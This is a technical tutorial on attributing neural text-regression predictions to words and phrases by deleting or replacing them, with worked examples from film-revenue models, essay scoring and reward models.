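# Measuring the effect of words and phrases in neural text regression by altering the input

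## What is text regression, and what does it mean to attribute a prediction to a phrase?

Text regression means predicting a number from a text. The number may be a price, a grade, a measure of risk or any other quantity on a scale, and the text may be anything from a one-line comment to a company's annual report. Besides a model's accuracy, the people who build it usually want to know which words raised or lowered the prediction for a given document, and by how much. In a linear model, they can read this from the coefficients. A neural network has no equivalent list of coefficients, so the most direct substitute is to delete or replace a phrase in the input, run the model again, and record how far the prediction moves.

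*Predicting Risk from Financial Reports with Regression* (Kogan, Levin and colleagues, 2009) is one of the early examples of text regression in finance. It used the words in the section of a company's annual report where management discusses the firm's condition to predict the volatility of the company's stock (the standard deviation of its returns) over the following year. "Net loss" and "going concern", an accounting term that comes up when a firm's survival is in doubt, raised the predicted risk, while "net income" and "dividends" lowered it. The text alone predicted almost as well as the previous year's volatility, which is a strong predictor, and combining the two worked slightly better than either alone.

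Film revenue is another case, which the next part of this section covers. The most consequential case today is probably the reward model, which gives a chatbot's reply a numerical score that developers use to train the chatbot. To build one, they take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this new layer a "scalar regression head".

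A reward differs from a revenue forecast because nobody observes the "true" reward of a reply. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, people ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and a model learned to give the preferred reply in each pair a higher reward. The training objective treats the difference between two rewards as the log odds that a person prefers the first reply, so a gap of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the objective unchanged. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, but the change in reward from deleting a phrase is meaningful, at least if the shortened reply still resembles the replies that people compared.

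### A linear model of film revenue

In *Movie Reviews and Revenues*, Joshi, Das and colleagues (2010) set out to predict a film's opening-weekend revenue from critics' reviews. They collected 7,082 reviews from seven outlets, covering 1,718 films released between 2005 and 2009. They kept only reviews published on or before a film's release date, so that no review could mention its opening revenue. They trained on the 1,147 films from 2005 to 2007, tuned on the 317 from 2008 and tested on the 254 from 2009. They also had metadata for each film: whether it was American, its running time, budget, genre and age rating, the number of screens it opened on, whether it opened in summer or on a holiday weekend, and whether its cast and director included Oscar winners or stars of high-grossing films.

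Joshi and colleagues turned reviews into numbers by counting n-grams, which are runs of n adjacent words. "A good thing" contains three n-grams of one word, two of two words and one of three. They used all three lengths, lowercased the text, reduced words to their stems and dropped any phrase that occurred in the reviews of fewer than five films. Each film's reviews became a long list of counts, most of them zero, with no record of where each phrase appeared.

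A linear model multiplies each count by a fixed number and adds up the results:

ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here ŷ is the predicted revenue, xⱼ is the number of times phrase j occurs, and βⱼ is its coefficient, the amount by which the prediction rises when the count of phrase j goes up by one and all other counts stay the same. The coefficient is in dollars because the prediction is. Deleting a phrase can change other counts too. For example, deleting "a good thing" from a review also deletes "good" and "good thing", each of which may have its own coefficient, so the effect of the deletion is the sum of several coefficients.

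There are far fewer training films than distinct phrases in their reviews, so many sets of coefficients would fit the training data perfectly, and most of them would predict new films badly. The usual remedy is to minimize the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. A Lasso penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values and sets many of them to exactly zero. A ridge penalty uses their squares instead and shrinks coefficients without eliminating them. Joshi and colleagues used the elastic net, which combines the two. The choice of penalty affects how to interpret a coefficient. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, point out that a Lasso model picks a few features from each correlated group, so a zero may only mean that another phrase already carries the same information.

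Joshi and colleagues judged accuracy by the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual revenue. Predicting the training average for every film gave an error of $11.7 million. N-grams alone reduced it to $7.6 million, metadata alone to $6.0 million, and the two together to about $5.75 million. The table lists some of the larger coefficients from the text-only model, which had one version of each phrase for all outlets and a separate version for each outlet.

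| Phrase | Outlet | Effect per occurrence ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| this series | all | +13.925 |
| torso | Variety | +9.054 |
| the franchise | LA Times | +5.112 |
| the sequel | Variety | +4.224 |
| will smith | Boston Globe | +2.560 |
| a good thing | LA Times | +1.117 |
| rate r | New York Times | −0.364 |
| bogeyman | all | −0.689 |

Most of these phrases identify the kind of film under review. By the researchers' preliminary estimate, words of praise or blame made up less than 15 percent of the features with non-zero coefficients. When they added the metadata, the fitted model kept only a few metadata features, because the phrases already served as proxies for the rest. "Torso" is harder to explain. A word needs to appear in the reviews of only five films to be included, so one or two box-office hits among them can give it a large coefficient. The $9 million the model adds for each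 "torso" probably reflects a handful of films.

### What a neural network changes

In a table of word counts, "sequel" and "follow-up" are unrelated columns. A neural network instead starts by looking up a vector for each word, which is a list of numbers adjusted during training. Words with similar uses tend to end up with similar vectors. Further layers then combine the word vectors into representations of longer stretches of text, as Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to them, commonly max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. Without that function, the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear model.

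The same function is the reason that a phrase no longer has one coefficient. Bitvai and Cohn (2015), in *Non-Linear Text Regression with a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, whose network cut the linear model's error on these films by about 40 percent, give the example of "scary", which is likely to matter differently for a children's film and an adult one. Take a toy network that predicts revenue, in millions of dollars, as

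10 − 4 · max(0, s + c − 1)

where s is 1 if "scary" occurs and 0 if not, and c does the same for "for children". With both phrases present the prediction is 6. Delete "scary" and it rises to 10, so the word was costing the film $4 million. In a review without "for children", deleting "scary" changes nothing at all. The weight on s is the same in both reviews, and the effect of the word is −4 in one and 0 in the other. A real network has millions of weights or more, and none of them is "the" weight of a phrase.

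Most language models, and the reward models that developers build from them, are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a vector. In every layer, it computes a set of attention weights for each token. These are non-negative numbers that sum to one and determine how much that token draws on each of the others. The layer uses them to average vectors derived from the other tokens, adds the average to the token's own vector, and passes the result through a small non-linear network. Several sets of attention weights, known as heads, operate in parallel. After many layers, the vector for "series" depends on the surrounding words as well as on "series" itself. In models that generate text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*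 (2025) explains that the usual reward model therefore computes its score from the last token's vector.

### Attributing a prediction

An attribution is a number that measures how much one part of the input contributed to one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the task as decomposing a single prediction into contributions, one per feature, and stress that every decomposition is relative to some reference. In a linear model over counts, the natural reference is a text without the phrase, and the attribution is the phrase's coefficient times its count, so two occurrences of "this series" contribute $27.85 million. Researchers also attribute predictions to training examples or to components inside the network, but those are separate problems.

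Attributions of this kind are local, meaning that they concern one document. A global effect summarizes a phrase over a whole collection, such as the 254 test films, usually by averaging local effects. In a linear model, the effect per occurrence is the same in every document, so it also serves as the global effect. In a network, the effect can vary between documents, and the average depends on which documents are included. If a phrase occurs in one test film and moves that prediction by $3 million, its average effect is $3 million over the films that contain it and about $12,000 over all 254. An average may also be near zero because the phrase raises some predictions and lowers others.

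Asking what a phrase "does" is also ambiguous, because one may want to know what the model uses or what causes the outcome in the world. Chen and colleagues show that these two aims can call for different calculations, though their data are tables, not texts. An applicant whom a bank's model has turned down needs attributions that are "true to the model", giving credit only to inputs the model uses. A biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a drug cares little about any one fitted model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, attributions that shared credit among correlated genes recovered more of the 40 than attributions that kept strictly to the fitted Lasso model.

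Altering a text and rerunning the model is a true experiment, but only on the model. If deleting "this series" lowers the forecast by $14 million, the model's output depends on the phrase, but this doesn't show that a critic could sell tickets by writing it. More likely, films in a successful series open well and critics mention the series. Sarpong and Commey list confusing attribution with causal analysis as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

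Let N be the set of phrases a document is divided into, and let S be any subset of N. Then f(S) is the prediction when only the phrases in S are present, and f(N) is the ordinary prediction. The effect of phrase i, measured by removing it alone, is f(N) − f(N∖{i}), where N∖{i} is every phrase except i. In the toy network above, f({scary, for children}) = 6 and f({for children}) = 10, so the effect of "scary" is −4.

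*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses an equivalent notation to show that 26 existing explanation methods differ only in how they remove features, which behavior of the model they track, and how they summarize the results. The choice of how to remove features is unavoidable because most models need a complete input and have no built-in way to leave a phrase out, so f(S) has no definite value until someone decides what to put in place of the missing phrases. The results need summarizing because even a text of only 20 phrases has more than a million possible selections S, each with its own prediction.

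An attribution from any method may be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution describes what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The benchmark *ERASER* (2019) provides two common measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is f(N) − f(N∖R), the change in the prediction from removing R, the phrases that the attribution ranks highest. Sufficiency is f(N) − f(R), the change from keeping only those phrases, so a value near zero is good.

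Other methods leave the text as it is and inspect the network's internals. A gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes as the numbers in a word's vector change. A single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for every word, whereas removal needs another run of the model for each phrase. But a gradient describes an infinitesimal change, and any edit to a text is larger than that. Where the model's response has leveled off, the gradient can be zero even though deleting the word would change the prediction a lot. Attention weights are also easy to obtain, but they show how a layer mixes its vectors, not how the mixing affects the output. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022) describes a dispute over these weights in which two studies from 2019 found that they correspond only weakly and inconsistently to the importance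 of words, and a third responded that one cannot judge an attention layer apart from the rest of the model.

Altering the input measures something simpler, the model's output for the edited text. The interpretation stays simple only if one reports the differences in output themselves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) considers methods whose scores sum to the total change from the reference and add up across models when the models are added together. It proves that a positive score from any such method does not in general imply that increasing the feature increases the output. The Shapley value is one of these methods, even though it is computed entirely from differences between values of f(S). It averages a phrase's effect over all the orders in which the phrases could be added to the text.

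## What does removing one phrase at a time measure?

The simplest way to measure a phrase's effect is to remove it and calculate how much the prediction changes, f(N) − f(N∖{i}). Researchers call this single removal, leave-one-out, omission or occlusion. Bitvai and Cohn used a version of it to find the phrases that changed their forecasts of film revenue. Their results are easy to misread without knowing how the network combines phrases, so this section describes the network first.

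### The film revenue network

The input is a film's reviews joined into one text, about 2,600 words for the average test film. Each word has a vector of about 300 numbers from word2vec, an existing collection computed from Google News articles. Bitvai and Cohn left the vectors unchanged because adjusting them during training made the forecasts slightly worse.

Next come the convolutions. A convolution of width two takes each pair of adjacent words, joins their vectors into one list of 600 numbers, and multiplies that list by a set of weights to get a score. Each set of weights is a filter, and the same filter scores every pair in the text. The network has hundreds of filters for each of three widths, so it scores every single word, every pair and every run of three. Negative scores become zero. For phrase i and filter j, with xᵢ the joined word vectors and wⱼ the filter's weights, the score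 is

hᵢⱼ = max(0, wⱼ · xᵢ)

Max pooling then keeps only the highest score that each filter gave to any phrase in the text:

pⱼ = maxᵢ hᵢⱼ

The network turns a text of any length into a list with one number per filter. The list does not record where each filter's highest-scoring phrase appeared or how often it occurred. Three hidden layers then transform the list, and a final layer predicts revenue from the result. In the version of the network that also received metadata, the error fell from $6.3 million with no hidden layer to $3.9 million with one and $3.4 million with three.

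| Model | Input | Mean absolute error ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | text | 8.0 |
| Linear (best) | text, metadata and further features | 5.7 |
| Neural | text | 6.3 |
| Neural | metadata | 3.9 |
| Neural (best) | text and metadata | 3.4 |

Bitvai and Cohn report a 40 percent improvement, with error falling from 5.7 to 3.4, but both of those models used metadata. On text alone, the error fell from 8.0 to 6.3, about 21 percent. (The paper's prose gives 6.0 for the neural text model, but its results table lists that figure for a model whose input also included the outlet that published each review.) The phrase analysis used the text-only network, which had nearly twice the error of the best model and no information about a film's budget or genre beyond what critics wrote.

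### Zeroing a phrase

Bitvai and Cohn measured a phrase's effect by setting its input to the convolution to zeros, rerunning the network and noting how much the forecast changed. They did this for each phrase in turn, in every test film, and reported the smallest, largest and average change and the number of occurrences.

In this network, zeroing a phrase removes its effect on the maximum, because a filter's score for a list of zeros is zero, the lowest possible score. Phrases overlap, but Bitvai and Cohn chose to treat them as independent, so when they zeroed the pair "Hong Kong", they left the single words "Hong" and "Kong" in place.

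Deleting "Hong Kong" from a review would remove nine inputs: two single words, three pairs (such as "in Hong" and "Kong action") and four runs of three words. It would also join the words on either side, creating one new pair and two new runs of three. Bitvai and Cohn's procedure zeros only the pair "Hong Kong", and no edit of the text would give the network that input. Their number is the pair's contribution beyond that of its two words, much like the separate coefficient for "Hong Kong" in a linear model. It doesn't measure what the network would have forecast if the critic had never mentioned Hong Kong.

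Here are some of the effects they found.

| Phrase | Smallest ($ thousand) | Largest | Average | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sequel | 20 | 4,400 | 2,300 | 28 |
| flick | 0 | 3,700 | 1,600 | 22 |
| k / | 1,500 | 3,600 | 2,200 | 3 |
| action | −7 | 1,500 | 700 | 105 |
| Hong Kong | −440 | 40 | −85 | 11 |
| independent | −990 | −2 | −320 | 12 |
| some strong language | −1,600 | 6 | −520 | 13 |
| Mildly raunchy language | −3,100 | −3,100 | −3,100 | 1 |

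"Sequel" is unsurprising given what Joshi and colleagues' linear model had found. "K /" is one reviewer's mannerism. That mannerism, an unusual apostrophe in "they're" and a garbled character code identify the site that published the review, and sites differ in which films they cover. The most negative entries rest on little evidence, because three of the five lowest-ranked phrases occur only once.

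Other results show that the effect of a word or phrase depends on the words around it. "13-year", as in "13-year old", raised the forecast for *New in Town*, a romantic comedy, and lowered it for *Zombieland*, a horror film. This network had no genre field, so the difference must come from the other words in the reviews. "Functional" was neutral on its own, but "functional at best" was strongly negative. A linear model with a separate coefficient for each phrase could reproduce the result for "functional" but not the one for "13-year".

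The text-only network's predictions were off by $6.3 million on average. The average effect of "sequel" is more than a third of that, and the average effect of "Hong Kong", $85,000, is about one seventy-fourth. The $85,000 is an exact measure of this network's response to the phrase, but it is no guide to what a mention of Hong Kong indicates about a film's takings. A second network with the same accuracy might well respond to the phrase in the opposite direction, and Bitvai and Cohn report no repeated training runs that would test this.

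### Why most removals change nothing

About 95 percent of phrases had no effect on the forecast. Because these included common words of praise and blame, Bitvai and Cohn conclude that text regression is a different problem from sentiment analysis. They do not explain why so many phrases had no effect, but for most of them the model's architecture may be a simpler reason.

An average test film has 2,605 words, which make 2,605 single words, 2,604 pairs and 2,603 runs of three, or 7,812 phrases counting repeats. The pooled list seems to have about 1,058 entries. Bitvai and Cohn give this as the size of their layers, and it reproduces their total of roughly 4 million weights outside the word vectors. Each entry comes from the phrase that scores highest on one filter, so at most 1,058 of the 7,812 phrases, under 14 percent, can affect the forecast. Removing any of the other 86 percent must have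 exactly zero effect. The real share of zeros will be higher, because one phrase can score highest on several filters, and because a phrase that occurs twice gets the same score both times, so zeroing one copy changes nothing. A figure of 95 percent is about what one would expect, whatever the network had learned about sentiment.

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, confirm that in classifiers of the same design, phrases that win no filter do not influence the decision. They add that many winning phrases don't matter either, because a phrase can win a filter with a low score if every other phrase scores lower. In a model that sorted short film reviews into positive and negative, they set a threshold for each filter and replaced every winning score below it with zero. This zeroed about 44 percent of the pooled values,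 and accuracy rose slightly.

Bitvai and Cohn also tried summing or averaging the scores instead of taking the maximum, and these versions forecast about as well. With a sum, every phrase with a positive score would contribute to the next layer, and far fewer removals would give exactly zero. Two networks of similar accuracy could thus produce very different lists of phrases "without effect", which makes the zeros weak evidence for the conclusion about sentiment analysis. That conclusion may still be right, since Joshi and colleagues also found that sentiment words carried little of the weight in their linear model.

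"Hit" has a count of 72 and "they're" a count of 68, yet neither has a smallest effect of zero. If most phrases have no effect in most films, this is hard to believe unless the table omits the cases in which nothing changed. If it does omit them, the average effect of "sequel" over all films whose reviews contain the word is smaller than $2.3 million.

A toy network with a single filter shows what single removal picks up. Let the forecast be

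$10 million + $1 million × (highest score in the text)

and suppose that "sequel" scores 2.0, "flick" 1.4 and the best of the other phrases 1.0.

| Removed | Highest remaining score | Forecast ($ million) | Drop ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.0 | 12.0 | – |
| sequel | 1.4 | 11.4 | 0.6 |
| flick | 2.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| sequel and flick | 1.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Removing "sequel" lowers the prediction by $0.6 million, which is the difference between its score and the score of "flick", not its full score. Removing "flick" alone changes nothing. Removing both lowers the prediction by $1.0 million, so $0.4 million of their combined effect does not show up when each word is removed separately. If the review did not contain "sequel", removing "flick" would lower the prediction by that $0.4 million. These scores are invented, but the measured effect of "flick" ranges from zero to $3.7 million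 across films.

Removing one phrase at a time shows whether the model's prediction depends on that phrase when the rest of the text is present. A phrase can be informative to the model and still have a measured effect of zero because another phrase carries the same information.

### Redundancy in current language models

Max pooling is an extreme case of a problem that arises wherever a text repeats itself. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied this problem in long documents such as financial reports, where a figure in a chart often reappears in a sentence or a summary. For each question about a document, they recorded every place that by itself supplied the needed fact, then hid either the officially marked place or all of them. Among the questions that GPT-6.1 Sol had answered correctly and that had a copy of the fact elsewhere, it still answered 94 percent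 correctly when only the marked place was hidden, and 53 percent when every recorded copy was hidden. Across four models, between 41 and 56 percent of correct answers stayed correct when the marked place was hidden but not when every recorded copy was. The samples are small, 25 to 32 questions per model, but the gap is large for each model.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish the necessity of one region from dependence on the fact it states. Hiding only that region tests its necessity, while hiding every copy of the fact tests dependence on the fact. If regions A and B both state the fact, hiding either or both cannot show which one the model used, because the results would be the same in either case.

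Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, found the same pattern in language models that closely resemble text regression models because they output probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. For 3,279 questions about documents, they removed one sentence or table row at a time and ranked the pieces by how much the probability of the model's answer fell. They then checked whether people had marked the top-ranked piece as evidence. They compared the results with those of their own method, which predicts the removal effects from the model's attention weights.

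Single removal was nearly as good as the attention-based method on questions where deleting one marked piece lowered the probability by at least 0.05. It was 1.2 percentage points behind on one model and 4.6 on another. On the remaining questions, it was 20 to 30 points behind on the first model and 34 to 42 on the second. Some of these questions had duplicate evidence, and the model could answer others without the document. Cheng and colleagues write that single removal "collapses" on these questions, which is fair if the aim is to find the passage that supports an answer. The measurements still describe the model correctly, because removing any single piece made little difference to the output.

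The other limitation is the amount of computation required. With one run per removal, an average film needs nearly 7,800 runs and the 254 test films need about two million. This is feasible for a network with 4 million weights, but usually not for a language model with billions of weights and a long input. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that under certain conditions the number of runs need not grow with the length of the text. They assign each token a number from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed) and treat the output as a smooth function of these numbers. They then estimate the effects of all the single removals together by changing many of the numbers at once in random combinations and computing gradients for every token in the same pass. For a maximum error of ε, the number of runs is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, although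 each run takes more computation than an ordinary one.

The guarantee holds only if the higher-order terms in the function's Taylor expansion shrink fast enough, a condition that Liaw and colleagues call stability. They found that the terms for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, were consistent with stability. In their experiments, they gradually mask other tokens' attention to a token, so the method estimates the effect of masking the token, not of deleting it from the text.

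### Erasure and the omission score

Removing one word at a time can also measure each word's effect on the network's vector for the whole sentence, rather than on a prediction. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016) defines a word's omission score as the distance between the sentence's vectors with and without that word. This works for a network with no single output to explain, but a distance has no sign, so the score can't distinguish a word that raises a prediction from one that lowers it.

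Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured how much erasing a word hurts the model's accuracy. Let S be the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, which is its loss on that example, and let S′ be the loss after the erasure. The importance of a word is the average, over all test examples that contain it, of

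(S′ − S) / S

The paper prints the difference in the opposite order, but its tables follow the version given here, in which a positive score means the word helped. A negative score means the word misled the model. The word with the most negative score in the paper's sentiment data was "revelatory", in a review that called a film flat "but with a revelatory performance". Erasing it cut the loss by 90 percent.

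This is useful for finding errors, but it differs from Bitvai and Cohn's measure because the score depends on the correct label as well as on the model. For regression, the equivalent would be the change in the forecast's error rather than in the forecast itself. A word that raises a forecast by $2 million would be helpful for a film whose revenue the model underestimates and harmful for one whose revenue it overestimates.

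Dividing by S also makes the score larger when the model starts out more confident. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and erasing a word reduces this to 0.35, the score is about 103. A fall from 0.60 to 0.35 scores only about 1.1. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in a network that reads sentences in both directions and 3.3 in a simpler one. Li and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the more advanced network is more sensitive to sentiment words, but some of the gap may be due only to its greater confidence.

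To handle redundancy, they also proposed looking for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Checking every set would take too long, so they trained a second model to choose the words. Its reward was 1 divided by the number of words removed if the label changed and 0 if it did not, minus a penalty for choosing scattered words. A regression model has no label to change, so one would have to pick a threshold instead, such as a $1 million fall in the forecast. In the toy network, the smallest set that reaches this threshold is "sequel" and "flick".

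A less expensive remedy is to remove longer stretches and share out the effect. The version in Poerner, Roth and Schütze's *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (2018) scores word t by removing, one at a time, each run of m words that contains it:

φ(t) = (1/m) · Σₖ [ f(N) − f(N∖Wₖ) ]

where W₁ to Wₘ are the m runs. With m = 1 this is ordinary single removal. Suppose the toy review contains the words "the sequel flick that", and let m = 2. Removing "the sequel" costs $0.6 million, "sequel flick" $1.0 million, and "flick that" nothing. The score of "sequel" is the average of 0.6 and 1.0, or 0.8, and "flick" now gets 0.5 where single removal gave it zero. But "the" gets 0.3 merely for standing next to "sequel". And if the review mentioned the sequel in its first line and used the word "flick" in its last, no short run would cover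 both, and "flick" would be back at zero.

Poerner and colleagues tested this score by removing runs of one, three and seven words, using a network with max pooling that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They built documents from sentences of different reviews and checked whether the top-scoring word came from a review with the predicted label. It did in 61, 59 and 70 percent of cases respectively, compared with 66 percent for a random word and 96 percent for the best method they tried. On newsgroup posts, with the same type of network and 20 topics, the score succeeded in 76 to 84 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for a random word. So max pooling alone doesn't make the method fail. The method probably did poorly on Yelp because a mixed document contains many interchangeable words of praise, so removing a few makes no difference.

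### Exclusion-Inclusion

Maji, Bali and colleagues (2020), in *Exclusion and Inclusion*, designed a removal method specifically for phrases and with regression in mind. They applied it to a network that grades student essays. The method has two steps. It begins by comparing the network's error with and without each phrase. If including the phrase makes the error smaller, the phrase is important. The method replaces all the other phrases with zeros. It then removes each important phrase in turn from what remains and reports the change as a percentage:

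EI = 100 × (ŷ_in − ŷ_ex) / ŷ_in

Here ŷ_in is the prediction with the phrase and ŷ_ex the prediction without it.

The percentage works for comparing phrases within one essay, as long as the predicted grade is well above zero. In other cases it can be misleading. If a phrase raises a prediction from 9.5 to 10, its score is 5 percent. If it raises a prediction from −0.4 to 0.1, the effect is the same size but the score is 500 percent. The score is undefined when the prediction is zero, and its sign flips when the prediction is negative, so a phrase that raises a prediction from −3 to −2 gets −50 percent, as if it had lowered it. Reward models routinely output negative numbers, and their zero point is arbitrary, yet moving it would change all of these percentages. The plain difference ŷ_in − ŷ_ex has none of these problems.

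The first step has a deeper flaw, because it uses the true grade. Suppose the network predicts 7 for an essay, and 8 when a certain phrase is removed. The phrase lowers the prediction by one point. If the true grade is 6, including the phrase reduces the error from 2 to 1, so the phrase counts as important. If the true grade is 8, including it raises the error from 0 to 1, so the phrase counts as unimportant and the method never reports its effect, even though the network and the essay are the same. When a network grades an essay too low, this step therefore tends to discard the phrases responsible, the ones a writer or developer would want to see. For a new essay with no grade yet, Maji and colleagues advise skipping the step.

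They justify this rule by analogy with significance tests on the coefficients of a linear model. But a significance test assesses whether an effect could be due to chance in the sample, and comparing two errors on one essay can't show that. They also assert, without proof, that keeping only the important phrases never increases the error, which is false even for an additive model. If the true grade is 7, the prediction is 8, and two phrases each add 1.5 points, removing either phrase alone lowers the prediction to 6.5 and the error from 1 to 0.5, so both phrases count as unimportant. Removing both lowers the prediction to 5 and raises the error to 2. The published pseudocode also appears to apply the rule in reverse, marking words as unimportant when leaving out more of them increases the error.

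The paper's evidence consists of five sentences with sentiment labels and one graded essay, with phrases colored by their effect. In the essay, misspelled words and late repetitions of "hand eye coordination" lower the grade. These results are plausible, but the paper does not test whether they are faithful to the network or compare them with plain single removal.

In a follow-up, *An Interpretable Deep Learning System for Automatically Scoring Request for Proposals*, Maji, Appe and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 1,300 bids for US healthcare contracts, averaging about 5,000 words, to predict the scores officials gave them. For 100 documents, they asked experts to highlight the words and phrases likely to help them write better bids. Agreement with the experts was 0.85 for Exclusion-Inclusion and 0.78 for SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, applied to the same network. SHAP scored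 single words here, while Exclusion-Inclusion could select whole phrases, which people may find more useful regardless of how the network uses them. Because the experts judged only the documents, the comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness to the network.

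## What should take the place of a removed phrase?

Bitvai and Cohn filled the gap with zeros. They could also have closed the gap, put a placeholder token in it, or inserted a different phrase. Each choice gives f(N∖{i}) a different value, so the phrase's measured effect changes too.

This table shows invented predictions from a model that predicts a reviewer's rating, from 1 to 10, for the sentence "The sequel is a bit disappointing."

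| In place of "a bit" | Predicted rating | Effect of "a bit" |
|---|---|---|
| "a bit" (the original) | 4.0 | – |
| nothing | 3.2 | +0.8 |
| a token for unknown words | 4.3 | −0.3 |
| "very" | 2.4 | +1.6 |
| "not" | 6.6 | −2.6 |
| weighted average of "very", "a bit" and "not" | 3.9 | +0.1 |

None of these effects is wrong, because each answers a different question.

Deleting a phrase shows what the model predicts for the shorter text, which is sensible to ask if somebody could have written that text. Deleting "disappointing" from "The sequel is a bit disappointing" would leave a sentence fragment, and the measured effect would include the model's response to the fragment. Deletion also shortens the text and moves the later words forward. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, point out that changing the number or position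 of tokens has its own direct effect, which is hard to separate from the effect of losing the word. For example, if a reward model gives longer replies higher scores, deleting any phrase will lower the score a little.

Replacing a phrase with a zero vector shows what the network computes when that position carries no signal. In Bitvai and Cohn's network, a zeroed phrase drops out of the pooling. A transformer's layers instead process the zeros like the vector of an unfamiliar word. The term "zero" is also ambiguous. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use it for the token numbered zero in the vocabulary. This is the padding token that fills up short texts, and its vector need not consist of zeros.

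Substituting a mask token or unknown-word token comes closest to measuring what the model predicts when a word is present but its identity is unknown. This works only if the model has learned to use the token that way. BERT, a 2018 language model that many of these studies use, learned by filling in masked words, but a regression model built on BERT usually has no mask tokens in its own training data. Models that generate text, such as Llama, usually have no mask token. One can instead insert a made-up filler string, or block attention to the word so that it keeps its position but no other token draws on it.

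Replacing a phrase with a neutral one compares two wordings. If "this film" replaces "this series" in the linear model of film revenue, the effect is the difference between the two phrases' coefficients, so it depends as much on the replacement as on the original. A phrase that seems neutral to readers may still raise or lower the model's prediction. For example, critics may write "film" more often about art-house releases, and a revenue model could have learned that association. Amara and colleagues describe choosing a replacement by the distance between word vectors, but they add that the cutoff is subjective and call the method of replacement "an unresolved question".

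### Averaging over likely words

Kim and colleagues avoid choosing a single replacement. They mask a word, have BERT estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to stand there, and average the predictions:

f̄ᵢ = Σ_w p(w | rest of the text) · f(text with w in position i)

They call this input marginalization. The attribution is f(N) − f̄ᵢ, or a difference in log odds for the classifiers they studied. It measures how the prediction differs from the average prediction for texts that have the same words everywhere else. In the table above, the weights are 40 percent for "very", 40 for "a bit" and 20 for "not".

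In one of their examples, a classifier rates the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the comma after "clearly" with the padding token lowers the probability to 0.890, as if the comma mattered. With "a" in its place the probability is 0.977, and with "not" it is 0.457. The comma's measured effect is therefore 0.089, 0.002 or 0.522, depending on the replacement. BERT gives "not" a likelihood of 0.002 in that position, so "not" adds about 0.001 to the average effect weighted by likelihood.

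Across 500 predictions, words that people had marked as neutral got an average attribution of 0.053 with marginalization and 0.175 with the padding token. The choice of replacement can also change an attribution's sign. In two reviews that the classifier rated as negative, "bit" softened the word "disappointing". Only marginalization gave "bit" a negative attribution, because it compares the word with more assertive alternatives such as "very".

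These attributions depend on a second model as well as the one under study. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the attribution of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier had not changed. The method also takes a lot of computation. After discarding all words with a likelihood below 0.00001, they still had an average of 791 candidates per position. At that rate, processing the reviews of one average film would take about two million runs.

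Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a more basic difficulty, which is easy to see from the formula. If BERT gives the original word a probability of q, then

f(N) − f̄ᵢ = (1 − q) · (f(N) − average prediction with other words)

In "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the word's attribution is only about 2 percent of the effect of swapping it for another word. Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random ones three times, and the attributions of such words stayed near zero. Predictable words are common, since BERT's first guess was the actual word 49 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the dataset.

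They call this a theoretical flaw, which it is if the aim is to find the words the classifier uses. But marginalization measures what a word adds to the rest of the sentence, so a score near zero is right when the rest already implies the word. The problem resembles the redundancy that hides effects in single removal, and masking "stepping stone" as a whole should reduce it. Pham and colleagues suggest that the method may suit phrases better than single words.

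Pham and colleagues also found that the original evaluation was biased toward marginalization. Kim and colleagues had tested each ranking of words by replacing the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions. Marginalization came first in that test, but when Pham and colleagues deleted the words instead, deletion came first and marginalization last. In four further tests without this bias, they found no evidence that marginalization was better than deleting the word.

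### The out-of-distribution problem

Kim and colleagues developed their method because a text with a gap in it is out of distribution, unlike the training texts. Classifiers tend to be less confident about such inputs, so a gap can lower the predicted probability whichever word is missing, making unimportant words seem important. Regression models don't predict class probabilities, but a gap can still shift their predictions up or down.

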